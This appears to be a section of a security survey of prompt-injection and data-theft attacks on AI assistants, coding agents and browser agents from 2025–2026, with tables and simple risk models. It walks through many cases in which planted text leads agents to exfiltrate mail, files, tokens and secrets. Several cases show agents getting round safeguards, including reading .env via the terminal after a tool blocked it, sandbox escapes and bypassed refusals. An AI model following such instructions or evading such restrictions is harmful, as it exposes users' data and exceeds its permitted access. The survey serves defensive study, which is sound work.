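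Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers. Copilot removed private data from a web address before fetching it, but only on the first request. The researchers got it to make every request twice, and the second went out with the data intact. Their server then replied with a further instruction, so the attacker could use each answer to choose the next question. The exchange continued even after the user closed the tab.

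Because the later instructions came from the server, nobody could tell from the original link what the attacker was after. Varonis says there was no limit to the amount or type of data an attacker could take, but its published examples are more modest: the user's name and location, what Copilot had learned about the user, and a summary of the last conversation. Varonis told Microsoft about the flaw in August 2025, and Microsoft had patched it by January 13, 2026 (Windows Central, 2026). PointGuard AI's *Copilot “Reprompt” Attack Enables Session Hijack and Data Exfiltration (with VIDEO)* reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

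Varonis noted in January that Reprompt did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot. In June, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) showed that the same kind of link worked on the business product's search page, where Varonis had expected stronger guardrails. This attack could also reach more data than Reprompt, because Copilot searched with the employee's full permissions across mail, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive.

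Microsoft's defence against images in answers converted them into harmless text, but only after the model had finished writing. Copilot shows an answer as the model writes it, so the browser had already requested the image by then. This is a race condition, a flaw in which the outcome depends on which of two events happens first.

The content security policy still limited image requests to approved domains, but Bing was one of them. Bing's search-by-image feature fetches any image address it receives, so the browser contacted Bing and Bing's server then contacted the attacker's. Bing was already on the list of approved domains that Ravia published in his account of EchoLeak a year earlier. Whatever Microsoft did about the Teams route, it evidently left this similar one open.

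Microsoft assigned SearchLeak the number CVE-2026-42824 on June 4, 2026 and rated it critical, The Next Web reports. Its numerical scores were lower than that rating suggests. ThreatCluster, a news aggregator, lists 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database, and adds that nobody had observed real attacks. Microsoft's score was well above the database's for EchoLeak but below it for SearchLeak, so these scores are a poor guide to which flaw was worse.

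### Exits outside the assistant

ForcedLeak shows another way a list of approved domains can fail. Salesforce still trusted a domain whose registration had expired, so whoever registered it next could receive the data. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that Salesforce took back control of the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents by September 8, 2025. A Salesforce spokesperson told Hackread that the patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. An attacker could presumably still put instructions in the form.

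In other attacks, the data leaves through a program or server that the victim's employer may not be watching. ShadowLeak targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive mail and then visit a web address containing what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the request came from ChatGPT's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's computers might have no record of it. The researchers who discovered ShadowLeak reported that it succeeded in 100% of repeated controlled tests.

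Copilot Cowork, an agent inside Microsoft 365, could leak a user's files through Teams. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which Willison (2026) discussed on May 26, describes an attack in which the victim uploads a skill (a file of instructions for a recurring task) that someone else posted online. Five of the file's 81 lines are malicious. When the victim asks for a recap of the week, Cowork looks up download links for the victim's files and puts them into the addresses of images in a Teams message.

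According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asked permission before sending an email or posting a message, but in practice it did not ask when the recipient was the user. When the user opened such a message, Teams loaded the images in it, which sent links to the user's files to the attacker. The links were pre-authenticated, so anyone who had one could download the file without logging in. An attacker can normally extract only a short piece of text through a web address, but when that text is a pre-authenticated link, it can expose an entire spreadsheet.

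The attack succeeded in all five of PromptArmor's trials, but five trials is a small sample. An attack that works 55% of the time would succeed every time in about one in 20 sets of five trials. Cowork's automatic setting switched between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When PromptArmor selected only Opus 4.7, the more advanced model, it leaked more documents because it searched more thoroughly for recent work.

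PromptArmor treats the problem as a risk in the product's design and reports no fix for it. Its main advice for limiting the damage is to restrict excessive permissions. It also warns about scheduled tasks, because an automatic weekly recap gives the attack a new chance every week with no user there to stop it. PromptArmor's separate guide to securing Cowork lists other ways in besides skills, including emails and Teams messages, some of them from guests outside the company.

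Microsoft did repair a later flaw in the same product. Cowork ran code in a sandbox that was supposed to have no access to untrusted websites. But a service outside the sandbox, which copied files in and out, could reach those sites and would fetch any address that code inside the sandbox gave it. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* explains that a script in a malicious skill could use this service to collect commands from the attacker and send back the results. The attacker could read mail, files, chat history and data from connected plugins, and the script kept running after the user pressed stop. PromptArmor reported the flaw to Microsoft on June 24, 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on August 19 that it had fixed it.

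Chromium's browser kernel had a similar gap in 2008, when it still fetched pages from other websites for a compromised rendering engine. A sandbox is only as secure as the checks made by the more privileged program that serves it, and here that program had accepted any address.

### From the mailbox to other accounts

These attacks support Bhargava's warning about password resets. An attacker can request a reset link or a one-time code from a shop in the victim's name, but normally he can't read the message the shop sends. If he can make the victim's assistant read the message and send him the link or code, he can take over the victim's account at the shop, even though the victim never connected the shop to the assistant.

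An attacker may need to steal only an email's subject line. Varonis points out that subject lines often contain security codes, and in its example of SearchLeak the attacker's server receives a subject line with a code in it. These can include the codes that some sites email as a second check after the password, which may be all that an attacker with a stolen password still needs.

An attacker has little time to use a stolen code, because codes often expire within minutes. With EchoLeak, the attacker had to wait until the victim happened to ask Copilot something suitable, and by then a code would usually be useless. With SearchLeak, he could request the code first and then send the link, but the victim still had to click it quickly. The sandbox flaw in Cowork was the most convenient of the three because it let the attacker send commands while the script was running, so he could request a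 reset and then ask for the newest mail.

The formula for an attacker's gain, G = p × V × N − C, can take this into account with a larger V, the value of what the attack reaches:

V = v₀ + r₁v₁ + r₂v₂ + … + rₙvₙ

Here v₀ is the value of the data the assistant can open directly, v₁ to vₙ are the values of the victim's other accounts, and each r is the chance that the attacker can take over the corresponding account through email before the link or code expires. In the earlier example, the assistant with mailbox, drive, calendar and code was worth $200 to the attacker. If the victim has ten other accounts worth $30 each, and the attacker has a one in five chance of taking over each one, V rises by $60 to $260. With the same 2% success rate, 10,000 targets and $20,000 in costs, the expected gain rises from $20,000 to $32,000. This ignores the work of breaking into each account, which may be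 considerable.

Reading a user's mailbox doesn't help an attacker get into an account that requires a passkey (a cryptographic key held on the user's own device) or a code from a phone app, unless the site also lets people who have lost their phone recover the account by email.

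## Coding agents and their access to source code and credentials, 2025 to 2026

An attacker who can read a victim's mail still has to get into the victim's other accounts, and a passkey or an expired code can prevent that. On a software developer's computer, however, the credentials are often in ordinary files. Programs need to log in to databases, payment services and rented cloud servers when nobody is there to type a password, so developers give them secrets, also known as keys or tokens, which are long strings of characters that usually work for anyone who has them. Many developers keep these in a file named .env, next to the code that uses them.

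GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, analysed data from the second wave, in late 2025, of Shai-Hulud, a malicious program that spread through software packages. It found 294,842 copies of secrets on 6,943 compromised machines. There were 33,185 distinct secrets, each appearing about nine times on average, so deleting one copy would often leave others. GitGuardian reports that 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets, but SC Media, reporting on the same research, gives about 30%. SC Media adds that 3,760 of the distinct secrets (11%) still worked when GitGuardian checked. Some owners had probably cancelled theirs after the attack, so the share that works on an ordinary day may be higher.

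Private source code is valuable to attackers in itself, and it often contains more secrets. About a third of the internal repositories (shared folders of code and its history) that GitGuardian examined had secrets written directly into the code. Developers who maintain a package, a piece of code that other programs reuse, may also have a token on their machine for releasing new versions that other people install.

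### Running commands as the user

A coding agent such as Cursor, Claude Code or Google's Antigravity writes code and then runs it to test it. It does this through the terminal, where developers type commands to the operating system. The operating system normally treats the agent's commands as the developer's own, so they can open the .env file, use a stored cloud key or send new code to the company's repository without anyone approving each of these powers separately. Chrome's rendering engine, which like the agent processes text written by strangers, has almost none of these powers.

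In Dehghantanha's example, a user asks a coding assistant to find popular Python projects and set one up. One project's README, the file that explains how to install it, contains an attacker's instruction to download and run a harmful program. The assistant has good reason to read that file and run commands from it, so the harmful step looks much like the legitimate ones. Attackers can similarly exploit AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that many coding agents read automatically.

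Developers also connect their agents to code hosts, ticket systems and databases, and each connection brings its own permissions.

### One permission for public and private code

On GitHub, anyone with an account can normally file an issue on a public repository to report a bug or request a feature, but only people with the owner's permission can see a private repository. GitHub's MCP connector lets an AI application work with both kinds of repository. In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* described how a stranger could use an issue on a public repository to get data from private ones.

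Researchers set up an account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. They filed an issue on the game that contained instructions for an agent. The account's owner then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the game's open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public one. Anyone could then read about the owner's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

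heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the connector works through the user's account, so it can reach private repositories too. The owner was allowed to read the private code and write to the public repository, so each action was permitted on its own. Nothing checked whether private data was moving into a public repository. As with the Gemini calendar flaw, the stolen data never had to leave the service that held it.

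Invariant Labs calls this a critical vulnerability in the connector, but also says that the connector's code isn't at fault and that GitHub can't fix the problem alone. The second description seems more accurate, because GitHub's server receives a valid request from the owner's account and can't detect that an issue written by a stranger prompted it.

Invariant Labs proposes a rule, enforced by code outside the model, that lets an agent use only one repository per session. Like the same-origin policy, the rule restricts access based on where data belongs, regardless of the text's content. It would have stopped the Pac-Man attack at the first request for private code. But it would also stop an agent from updating an app and a library together when the developer keeps them in separate repositories. A narrower rule could forbid only writing to a public repository after reading a private one,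 but someone would then have to track every other public place the agent can write to.

Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, which may be why it finds ordinary access tokens too rigid. A developer can get much of the same protection by giving the connector a token that covers only the repositories needed for the job.

### A database role above the rules

Supabase hosts databases for apps. Its customers can use row-level security to limit which rows of a table each user may see. In a support system, for example, it can let a user read the messages on her own ticket but not on anyone else's.

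The security company General Analysis found a way for a customer to get around this limit through a developer's assistant. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes its explanation. The customer files a support ticket containing instructions for an AI agent. When a developer later asks Cursor to list the latest tickets, Cursor connects to the database through the service_role role, which bypasses row-level security. It reads the ticket and, following the instructions, copies the contents of a private table of access tokens into the ticket as a new message. The customer can then read the tokens because the access rules let her read her own ticket.

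In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase denied that its connector "bypasses" row-level security, which it said remained fully enforced, but conceded that the connector may run with higher privilege and had done so in this case. Supabase and General Analysis are describing the same arrangement, in which the rules applied to customers but not to an agent following a customer's instructions. Supabase also said that no leak of customer data through the connector had been reported.

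When Willison wrote about the attack in July 2025, Supabase already recommended a read-only mode in its documentation, which stops the agent from writing the stolen tokens into the ticket. Willison still considered the risk enormous, and Supabase agrees that prompt injection remains the main concern even in read-only mode. The agent may have another tool that can send out what it reads. Supabase still recommends the mode in later documentation, but developers have to turn it on by adding a setting to the connector's address.

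Supabase had also tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model not to follow commands in the results, and had experimented with classifiers. It found that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

Support tickets can also expose a developer's files. Many companies connect Zendesk, which handles customers' emails, to Jira, which tracks employees' work, so that an email automatically becomes a Jira ticket. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how a malicious ticket could make Cursor leak secrets from the repository or the developer's computer. Zenity Labs published the attack on August 1, 2025, according to Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025).

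*When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* (Willison, 2025) describes how the attacker disguised the request as encoded text from an error report. The decoded text was an instruction to find a piece of fruit in the repository, with the fruit described by the characters that begin a common type of access token. A filter that looked for words such as "password" or "credential" would probably have missed the request.

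### A restriction on one tool

Google released Antigravity, a code editor built around AI agents, in November 2025. A default setting was meant to keep secrets from the agent by blocking it from reading files listed in a file named .gitignore. Git, the program most developers use to record versions of their code, skips the files on that list. Developers usually include .env so that they don't publish the secrets in it by accident.

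PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack in which a user asks Gemini, the model running the agent, for help with an Oracle product and links to an online guide. The guide contains instructions in one-point type, too small for a person to notice. Gemini follows them and tries to open the .env file, but the file-reading tool blocks it. Gemini then gets the secrets by running cat, a terminal command that prints a file's contents, because the restriction doesn't apply to the terminal.

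The planted text included a request for the keys, but Gemini seems to have worked out on its own how to get them. Willison quotes its written reasoning, which raises the option of using the terminal after two other tools fail. A similar workaround would have failed in Chrome's 2008 sandbox, because Windows checked the rendering engine's permissions whichever part of its code tried to open a file. If Antigravity had run its agent under a separate account with no right to read .env, the terminal command cat would have failed too.

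Gemini sent the data out by putting the user's Amazon cloud keys and some code into a web address and having a second agent open it in a browser. Antigravity limits that browser to a list of approved sites, but the default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and see every request sent to it. This step works only if the user has enabled the browser tools. PromptArmor says it found three other ways to take data out that did not need those tools.

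Google paid about $2.4 billion to license the code of another AI editor, Windsurf, and built Antigravity on it. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Rehberger writes that he had reported flaws to Windsurf in May 2025 and found them again in Antigravity. He also got Antigravity to download and run a program of his choosing, with both Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. By default, the model decided whether a command was safe enough to run without asking the user. The models often refused openly malicious commands, but Rehberger regards such refusals as suggestions rather than a security boundary, and he got past them with a few tricks.

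Antigravity's strictest setting, Secure Mode, had a gap much like the one in the .gitignore restriction. Secure Mode was supposed to run every command in a sandbox with limited network access. CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* reports that researchers at Pillar Security found that a built-in file-search tool ran before Secure Mode could check it. The tool also passed its search pattern to another program without properly checking the pattern. Lisichkin (2026), in *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*, describes how an attacker could use the pattern to run any code. Pillar reported the flaw on January 6, 2026, and Google patched it on February 28.

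### An ordinary bug in OpenClaw

CVE-2026-25253, a flaw in OpenClaw, let an attacker take over an AI agent without fooling the model. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to their messages and files. A background program called the gateway runs the agent, and the user manages it through a web page. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), that page accepted a new gateway address from the link used to open it, then immediately connected to that address and sent the user's access token. If the link contained the address of an attacker's server, the attacker received the token.

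Most users had set up OpenClaw so that only their own computer could connect to it. In depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), the attacker gets around this through the victim's browser. A script on the attacker's page opens a WebSocket, a lasting two-way connection, to the gateway on the victim's machine. The same-origin policy does not block WebSockets, so the receiving program has to check which site a connection comes from, and OpenClaw's gateway did not do this.

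The stolen token also let the attacker change OpenClaw's safety settings to turn off confirmation requests and make commands run directly on the computer, outside the sandbox. The victim only had to click one link or visit one malicious page.

The advisory rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and lists version 2026.1.29 as the first with a fix. The fix makes the user confirm any new gateway address. In an assessment dated February 3, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed a proof of concept but no active exploitation (MITRE, *CVE-2026-25253*, 2026).

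Installing the new version stops this attack, but no update to GitHub's connector can rule out another attack through a malicious issue. Until a user updates, the ordinary bug is at least as dangerous, because it gives the attacker direct control of the computer without relying on a model to follow instructions.

### From one workstation to other people's computers

A thief who has copied a cloud key no longer needs the agent or the developer's computer, and what he can do depends on the key's permissions. A key that opens only a test database may be almost worthless, but an administrator's key can expose customers' records and let him rent servers at the victim's expense. Dehghantanha links overly broad token permissions to unexpected bills and to lateral movement, in which an attacker uses one system to get into others.

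A publishing token lets the attacker reach people who have never dealt with the victim. The attacker releases a new version of the victim's package containing code that searches for secrets. Other developers install it as a routine update, and the added code runs with their privileges. If some of them also have publishing tokens, the attacker can infect their packages too, which is how Shai-Hulud spread. Cancelling the first victim's token stops further releases under that name but does not affect copies that people have already installed.

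Whether such an attack keeps growing depends on how many new publishers each compromised publisher leads to:

R = d × t

Here d is the number of developers who install an infected package before someone removes it, and t is the share of them with a working token for publishing another package. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 developers install each infected package and 2% of them have such a token. R, the product of d and t, is then 4. Starting from one publisher, the attacker would have compromised 85 after three rounds (1 + 4 + 16 + 64). If the registry removes each infected package sooner, so that only 40 developers install it, R falls to 0.8 and the attack dies out after reaching about five publishers on average. Overlap between packages' users, which this calculation ignores, would slow the spread.

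The attack can therefore reach far more people than the attacker targeted, with little extra effort. Access to a mailbox rarely makes this possible, so a developer may be worth attacking even when few of the secrets on their machine still work.

None of the later steps requires AI. A coding agent gives the attacker another way to steal the first token, and it may also install packages that a developer would have checked more carefully. Willison imagines a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests. The download tool is also malicious and steals whatever data it can reach. Fetching files before a test is so common that he doubts an automatic check could recognise the attack.

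### What vendors leave to the user

When a researcher reported that Google's Antigravity editor could leak data through images, Google initially classed this as intended behaviour, according to the researcher's post, which Willison quotes. Google later listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection on its page for bug hunters as known issues that it was working to fix, and researchers could not claim rewards for reporting them. Antigravity also warned new users about data theft, and PromptArmor decided not to report its attack privately because Google already knew of the risk.

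Google paid for the report of the Secure Mode flaw, which broke a limit it had promised to enforce. *The Space Race* (Magid and Kupchik, 2026) describes a more conventional leak, in which Antigravity on a Mac exposed the user's access token to other devices on the network. Google paid for that report too, but dismissed another report by Magid and Kupchik because the attacker would already need access to the victim's computer.

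Other vendors let their customers choose what to connect. Supabase advises customers never to connect an agent to production data, the live data of a working app. But it admits in the same post that "vibe coders", who build software mostly by describing what they want to an AI, work directly on live databases instead of creating separate test ones, and have no security team to object. These users are therefore the most exposed to the attack and the least likely to follow the advice. Willison similarly complained that the note-taking service Notion lets users decide which connectors to enable, even though few are likely to understand the threat.

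Vendors also expect users to check what an agent does. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that careful developers could avoid the GitHub attack by manually approving each action. Claude Desktop asks for approval by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Supabase also recommends manual approval but predicts that users will tire of it.

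An experiment by Anthropic suggests that requiring people to approve an agent's commands is weak protection. The company recruited 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced the command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Willison reports that only 13.6% of them refused it. Anthropic published the result in support of Claude Code's auto mode, in which software makes these decisions, so it had an interest in a low refusal rate. Paid testers may also take less care than people protecting their own credentials. But a real attacker would probably choose a command that looked harmless.

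Gemini followed instructions that Rehberger had hidden in source code and in a ticket using characters that do not appear on screen, so even a careful user could not have seen them. Antigravity also had no way to require approval before its agent used a connector's tools. Its Agent Manager encourages users to run several agents at once and check on them occasionally, which makes it even less likely that anyone will stop an attack in time.

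Users can more reasonably take responsibility for decisions they make once, such as which repositories a token covers. Willison advises developers to let agents see only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, which limits the damage even if nobody notices the theft. But setting this up takes time and some knowledge of security, and most people will probably keep the settings they are given. PromptArmor accepted Antigravity's recommended settings by clicking "next". To block the route PromptArmor used, a user would have had to remove a site that Google had put on the list of approved sites.

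## AI browsers and extensions, 2025 to 2026, and how far the browser comparison holds

A coding agent's access depends heavily on which secrets a developer has left on the machine. An agent in a web browser doesn't need to find any, because the browser already holds the cookies for every site where its user is logged in. Perplexity, an AI search company, announced its Comet browser in July 2025, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas that October. Google instead put Gemini into its existing browser, Chrome, and Anthropic made an extension called Claude for Chrome.

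Anthropic began with a small pilot of its Chrome extension in August 2025, saying that browser agents needed stronger safeguards. Edwards (2025), in *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*, reports that in the company's own tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time across 123 test cases.

### Reading one site and acting on another

A browser agent consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary code around the model. The harness gives the model a screenshot of the page, or a text version in which each button, link and box has a number. The model replies with an action, such as clicking number 12, and the harness carries it out. Iqbal points out that in the text version, an outside company's advertisement and the site's own checkout button are both just text.

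Suppose a user has a forum open in one tab and webmail in another. The same-origin policy stops a script on the forum from reading the mail. The agent, however, can read the forum, switch tabs, read the mail, and return to type private data from it into the forum. No script has broken the policy, and each site receives what looks like a visit from its logged-in user.

Users may have no way to keep a browser agent from using their logins. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* notes that the Claude extension is logged in wherever the user is, and that no setting prevents this. Google Cloud advertises similar access as an advantage for businesses, because the browser "holds the context of an employee’s workday".

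Browsers also rely on a person being present. They wait for a click before letting a site open a pop-up, ask the user before letting it use the camera, and show its address so the user can spot a fake. An agent can click without looking at the address. In a test described by Iqbal, researchers at the security company Guardio asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet entered the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking.

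### Comet and Atlas

Brave, which makes a competing browser and was building its own agent, examined Comet in July 2025. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, describes an attack that began with instructions in a Reddit comment, hidden behind a spoiler tag. The user only had to ask Comet to summarise the page.

Comet then opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address. It started a new login with that address, using a variant of Perplexity's web address that the browser treated as a different host, so the existing login did not apply. Perplexity emailed a one-time code. Comet opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, read the code, and posted it with the email address as a reply to the Reddit comment. The attacker could then use the email address and code to take over the Perplexity account.

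An attacker who steals codes through a mail assistant has to use them before they expire. With Comet, this was not a problem, because the agent requested the code and read it in the same run. The attacker also did not need a server to receive the data, because the agent could post it on Reddit from the user's account.

Brave reported the flaw on July 25. Perplexity responded with a fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. By August 13 the flaw appeared to be fixed, and Brave published its account on August 20. Brave later added that it had run more tests, found that Perplexity still hadn't fully prevented this kind of attack, and reported the problem again.

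Chaikin and Kaul Sahib recommend separating the user's request from page content, checking each proposed action against the request, and asking the user before sensitive steps. They also want browsers to keep agent browsing apart from normal browsing, since a tool that summarises Reddit discussions has no obvious need to open the user's mail.

PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* counts vulnerability reports from several research organisations between August and October 2025. The browser security company LayerX published one of them, CometJacking, in October. According to Iqbal, a crafted link could make the agent send out email and calendar data. The Reprompt and SearchLeak attacks on Microsoft's assistants also began with one click on a link. Brave described two more bugs the same month, and Willison (2025) could not tell from its account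 whether the affected vendors had fixed either. He remained deeply sceptical of browser agents as a category because such attacks were so easy to demonstrate.

OpenAI could learn from Comet's problems before it released Atlas. Kaul Sahib, in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, writes that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas, though he has an interest in saying so. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, tested Atlas that October and thought it behaved like an agent working from screenshots. If he is right, the model received a picture of each page, with nothing to mark which company supplied which part. In a December post on strengthening Atlas against prompt injection, quoted by Iqbal, OpenAI conceded that the problem was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

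### ShadowPrompt

Koi's *ShadowPrompt*, published in March 2026, describes how any website could send the Claude for Chrome extension a prompt that Claude treated as the user's own. This let an attacker control the extension, which had more than three million users, without hiding instructions in a page.

Anthropic had built a demonstration for new users in which a web page sends the extension a prompt to run. The extension accepted these messages from any host under the claude.ai domain. One such host served CAPTCHA puzzles, which test whether a visitor is human, from an outside company, Arkose Labs. Koi found that an old version of a puzzle was still online and had a cross-site scripting flaw, because it accepted messages from any website and rendered their text as HTML.

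An attacker's page could therefore load the old puzzle in an invisible frame and run a script in it. The script ran under a claude.ai address, so the extension accepted its prompt. The victim only had to visit the page, without clicking anything or granting permission. In Koi's demonstration, the attacker obtained a lasting access token for the victim's Gmail, Drive and contacts.

The same-origin policy would have separated the puzzle from Anthropic's main site because their hosts differ. The extension's rule ignored that difference and treated an outside supplier's code like Anthropic's own. Training Claude to distrust text on web pages would not have helped much, because the prompt came through the channel reserved for the user's requests.

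Anthropic confirmed Koi's report within a day, on December 27, 2025, and changed the extension on January 15 to accept messages only from the exact address https://claude.ai. It closed the report on January 27 but reopened it two days later, because people with older versions were still at risk until Arkose Labs repaired the puzzle, which it did on February 19. Koi, which sells software for monitoring extensions, praised Anthropic's response.

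### Forged clicks

The stricter rule still had a gap, because a browser extension can run scripts inside a web page, and those scripts appear to come from the page's own origin. In late April 2026, LayerX found that an attacking extension could use this to send Claude any prompt through claude.ai, and named the flaw ClaudeBleed. LayerX reports that the extension did not have to declare any permissions. Chrome's engineers had encountered a similar problem with extensions before 2019.

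Anthropic responded in May by replacing free text with nine fixed tasks. Three are practice exercises, three operate DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. When the user clicks a task's button on claude.ai, the extension opens its side panel with the matching prompt.

Browsers mark each click to show whether a person or a script made it. The security company Manifold found that Claude for Chrome did not check this mark, so a rogue extension could forge a user's click. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) says that Anthropic had changed what other extensions could request, but not which extensions could make requests.

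The flaw resembles cross-site request forgery because the extension acts without checking that the user meant to make the request. Manifold says one line of code would reject forged clicks (The Hacker News, 2026).

By default, the user still has to approve the task before Claude reads anything, and Manifold scored the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in that mode. It scored the flaw 9.6 if the user had turned on "Act without asking", because the task then runs silently. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, also describes the flaw as letting another extension make Claude read a user's Gmail. But neither account explains how the attacker would receive what Claude reads. The attacker can no longer write the prompt, so he might have to combine the forged click with instructions in an email that the task then opens. The 9.6 seems too high unless he has a second step like this.

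Manifold also found that an address containing a certain setting would open Claude's panel with permission checks off. Only the extension could build that address, so an attacker would need another bug to exploit it.

Manifold reported both problems on May 21. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and then closed both reports. It said it was already tracking the cause of the forged clicks under ClaudeBleed, which remained "open pending a complete fix". It also said the extension used the other setting only for tasks the user had told it to run unattended. Yet Anthropic had marked the internal ClaudeBleed report as resolved before June 9. The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80, dated July 7 and eight releases after the version Manifold tested, and found both flaws still there. Anthropic had released no patch by July 14.

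The forged click works with any Claude model the user selects, because the bug is in the extension's code. Three reports found that the extension accepted requests without verifying who made them. The requests came from a neighbouring host in the first report, another extension's script in the second, and a forged click in the third.

### The comparison, point by point

These cases make it possible to compare browser agents with the browsers whose history they partly repeat.

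| Point | Ordinary browser | Browser agent | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Runs strangers' pages and scripts | Reads the same pages, and plain text can be an attack | Yes, and the agent is more exposed |
| Concentration of sessions | Holds logins for many sites | Can use those logins together in one task | Yes |
| Scale | Billions of people use Chrome | Over three million for Claude's extension in March 2026 | Only for agents in the largest browsers |
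| Origin labels | Every document has one | The model's view of the page often omits them | No, but developers can restore many |
| Enforcement outside the attacked part | A separate process refuses requests for another site's data | The harness can refuse an action, but crossing sites is often the task | Partly |
| Repeatable behaviour | The same request meets the same rule | The model may respond differently each time | No for the model, yes for the code around it |
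| Patching | Removes a faulty check or memory error | Removes such bugs, but not the model's susceptibility to instructions | Partly |

Web pages contain a lot of text that the site's own staff didn't write. According to a count cited by Iqbal, 92% of pages included content from outside companies, and the median site among the thousand most popular included 66 outside parties. The usual defence against cross-site scripting targets code, so it leaves English sentences unchanged, and these can still influence an agent.

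Under Site Isolation, Chrome can treat a page process's request for another site's data as a sign of compromise. But an agent asked to copy a hotel's address from an email into a taxi booking has to read from one site and write to another. Code can block the transfer, but whether it should depends on what the user wanted, which the user expressed in ordinary language. Browser makers never had to solve this problem for web pages, and it is the most serious weakness in the comparison.

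An experiment by Iqbal shows how much chance affects whether a model follows an attack. He told a model to act like a compromised agent that obeys instructions in web pages, then gave it 1,091 real pages, each containing an attack. The model followed 797 of the attacks (73.1%) when it read whole pages. He then reran 20 of the attacks it had not followed, twice each. The model followed 18 of the 20 at least once, including 11 that it followed both times.

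That makes 29 successes in 40 reruns, or 72.5%. If the model had followed each attack independently with a probability of 73.1%, the expected numbers would have been about 19 and 11 pages. So a first failure is almost no guide to whether the next attempt will fail. Twenty pages is a small sample, and a model with normal instructions would presumably obey less often, but an attacker can also try again.

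Patching has had mixed results. Anthropic needed about three weeks to stop ShadowPrompt in its extension, whereas Brave got past Perplexity's first repair of Comet after a day. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) distinguishes bugs, which vendors can fix, from the authority an agent carries while it works, which patches don't change. This distinction explains why the Comet flaw was harder to repair than ShadowPrompt. But Borah goes too far in saying that two clean rounds of patching in 2026 did not reduce exposure, because the January fix stopped arbitrary websites from sending Claude prompts through the puzzle.

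The history of browsers therefore gives some reason for optimism about the software around the model. Checking origins exactly, requiring genuine clicks and updating automatically are familiar techniques, and they work the same way for an agent as for any other program. That history gives less reason for optimism about how the model decides whether to act on a page's text.

### Google's design for agents in Chrome

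In December 2025, Google published a design that extends its rules about origins to agents. Parker (2025) writes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that an attacker who compromises an unrestricted agent can effectively bypass Site Isolation. The design gives each task two sets of origins. The agent may read pages from the first set, and may read, click and type on pages from the second. Data from either set can go only to origins in the second.

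Before the agent opens a new origin, a separate model checks whether that origin is relevant to the user's request. A related model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action. It receives a description of the action but not the page's text, so instructions on a hostile page can't reach it directly. Code also blocks model-generated URLs unless they are known and public, since an invented URL could carry private data.

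Under this design, the attack on Comet should have failed when the agent tried to leave Reddit, because summarizing a Reddit page requires neither the user's Perplexity account nor Gmail. The hotel and taxi task is harder to protect because it needs both the mailbox and the booking site. An instruction hidden on the booking page could make the agent open a different email without leaving the permitted sites. The Critic might detect that this action doesn't fit the user's request, but it has little information to judge by.

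The browser enforces the sets of permitted origins in code, but a model decides which origins belong in them. Google can therefore guarantee that the agent stays within the sets more easily than it can guarantee that the sets contain the right origins. Google's first version was simpler than the full design and tracked only the set of origins on which the agent can act.

Chrome requires the user's confirmation before its agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The model has no direct access to saved passwords. For purchases and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause". A separate program scans each page for prompt injection while the agent works, and Google offers up to $20,000 for reports of serious breaches. Parker gives no figures for how often any of these protections fail.

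### Labelling each part of a page

Iqbal criticises Google's origin check because a page's origin doesn't identify everyone who wrote its content. If a shop's page loads an advertiser's script and the script adds a button, the browser gives the button the shop's origin. Chrome can hide an advertiser's content from the agent when it is in a separate frame, but this button passes the check.

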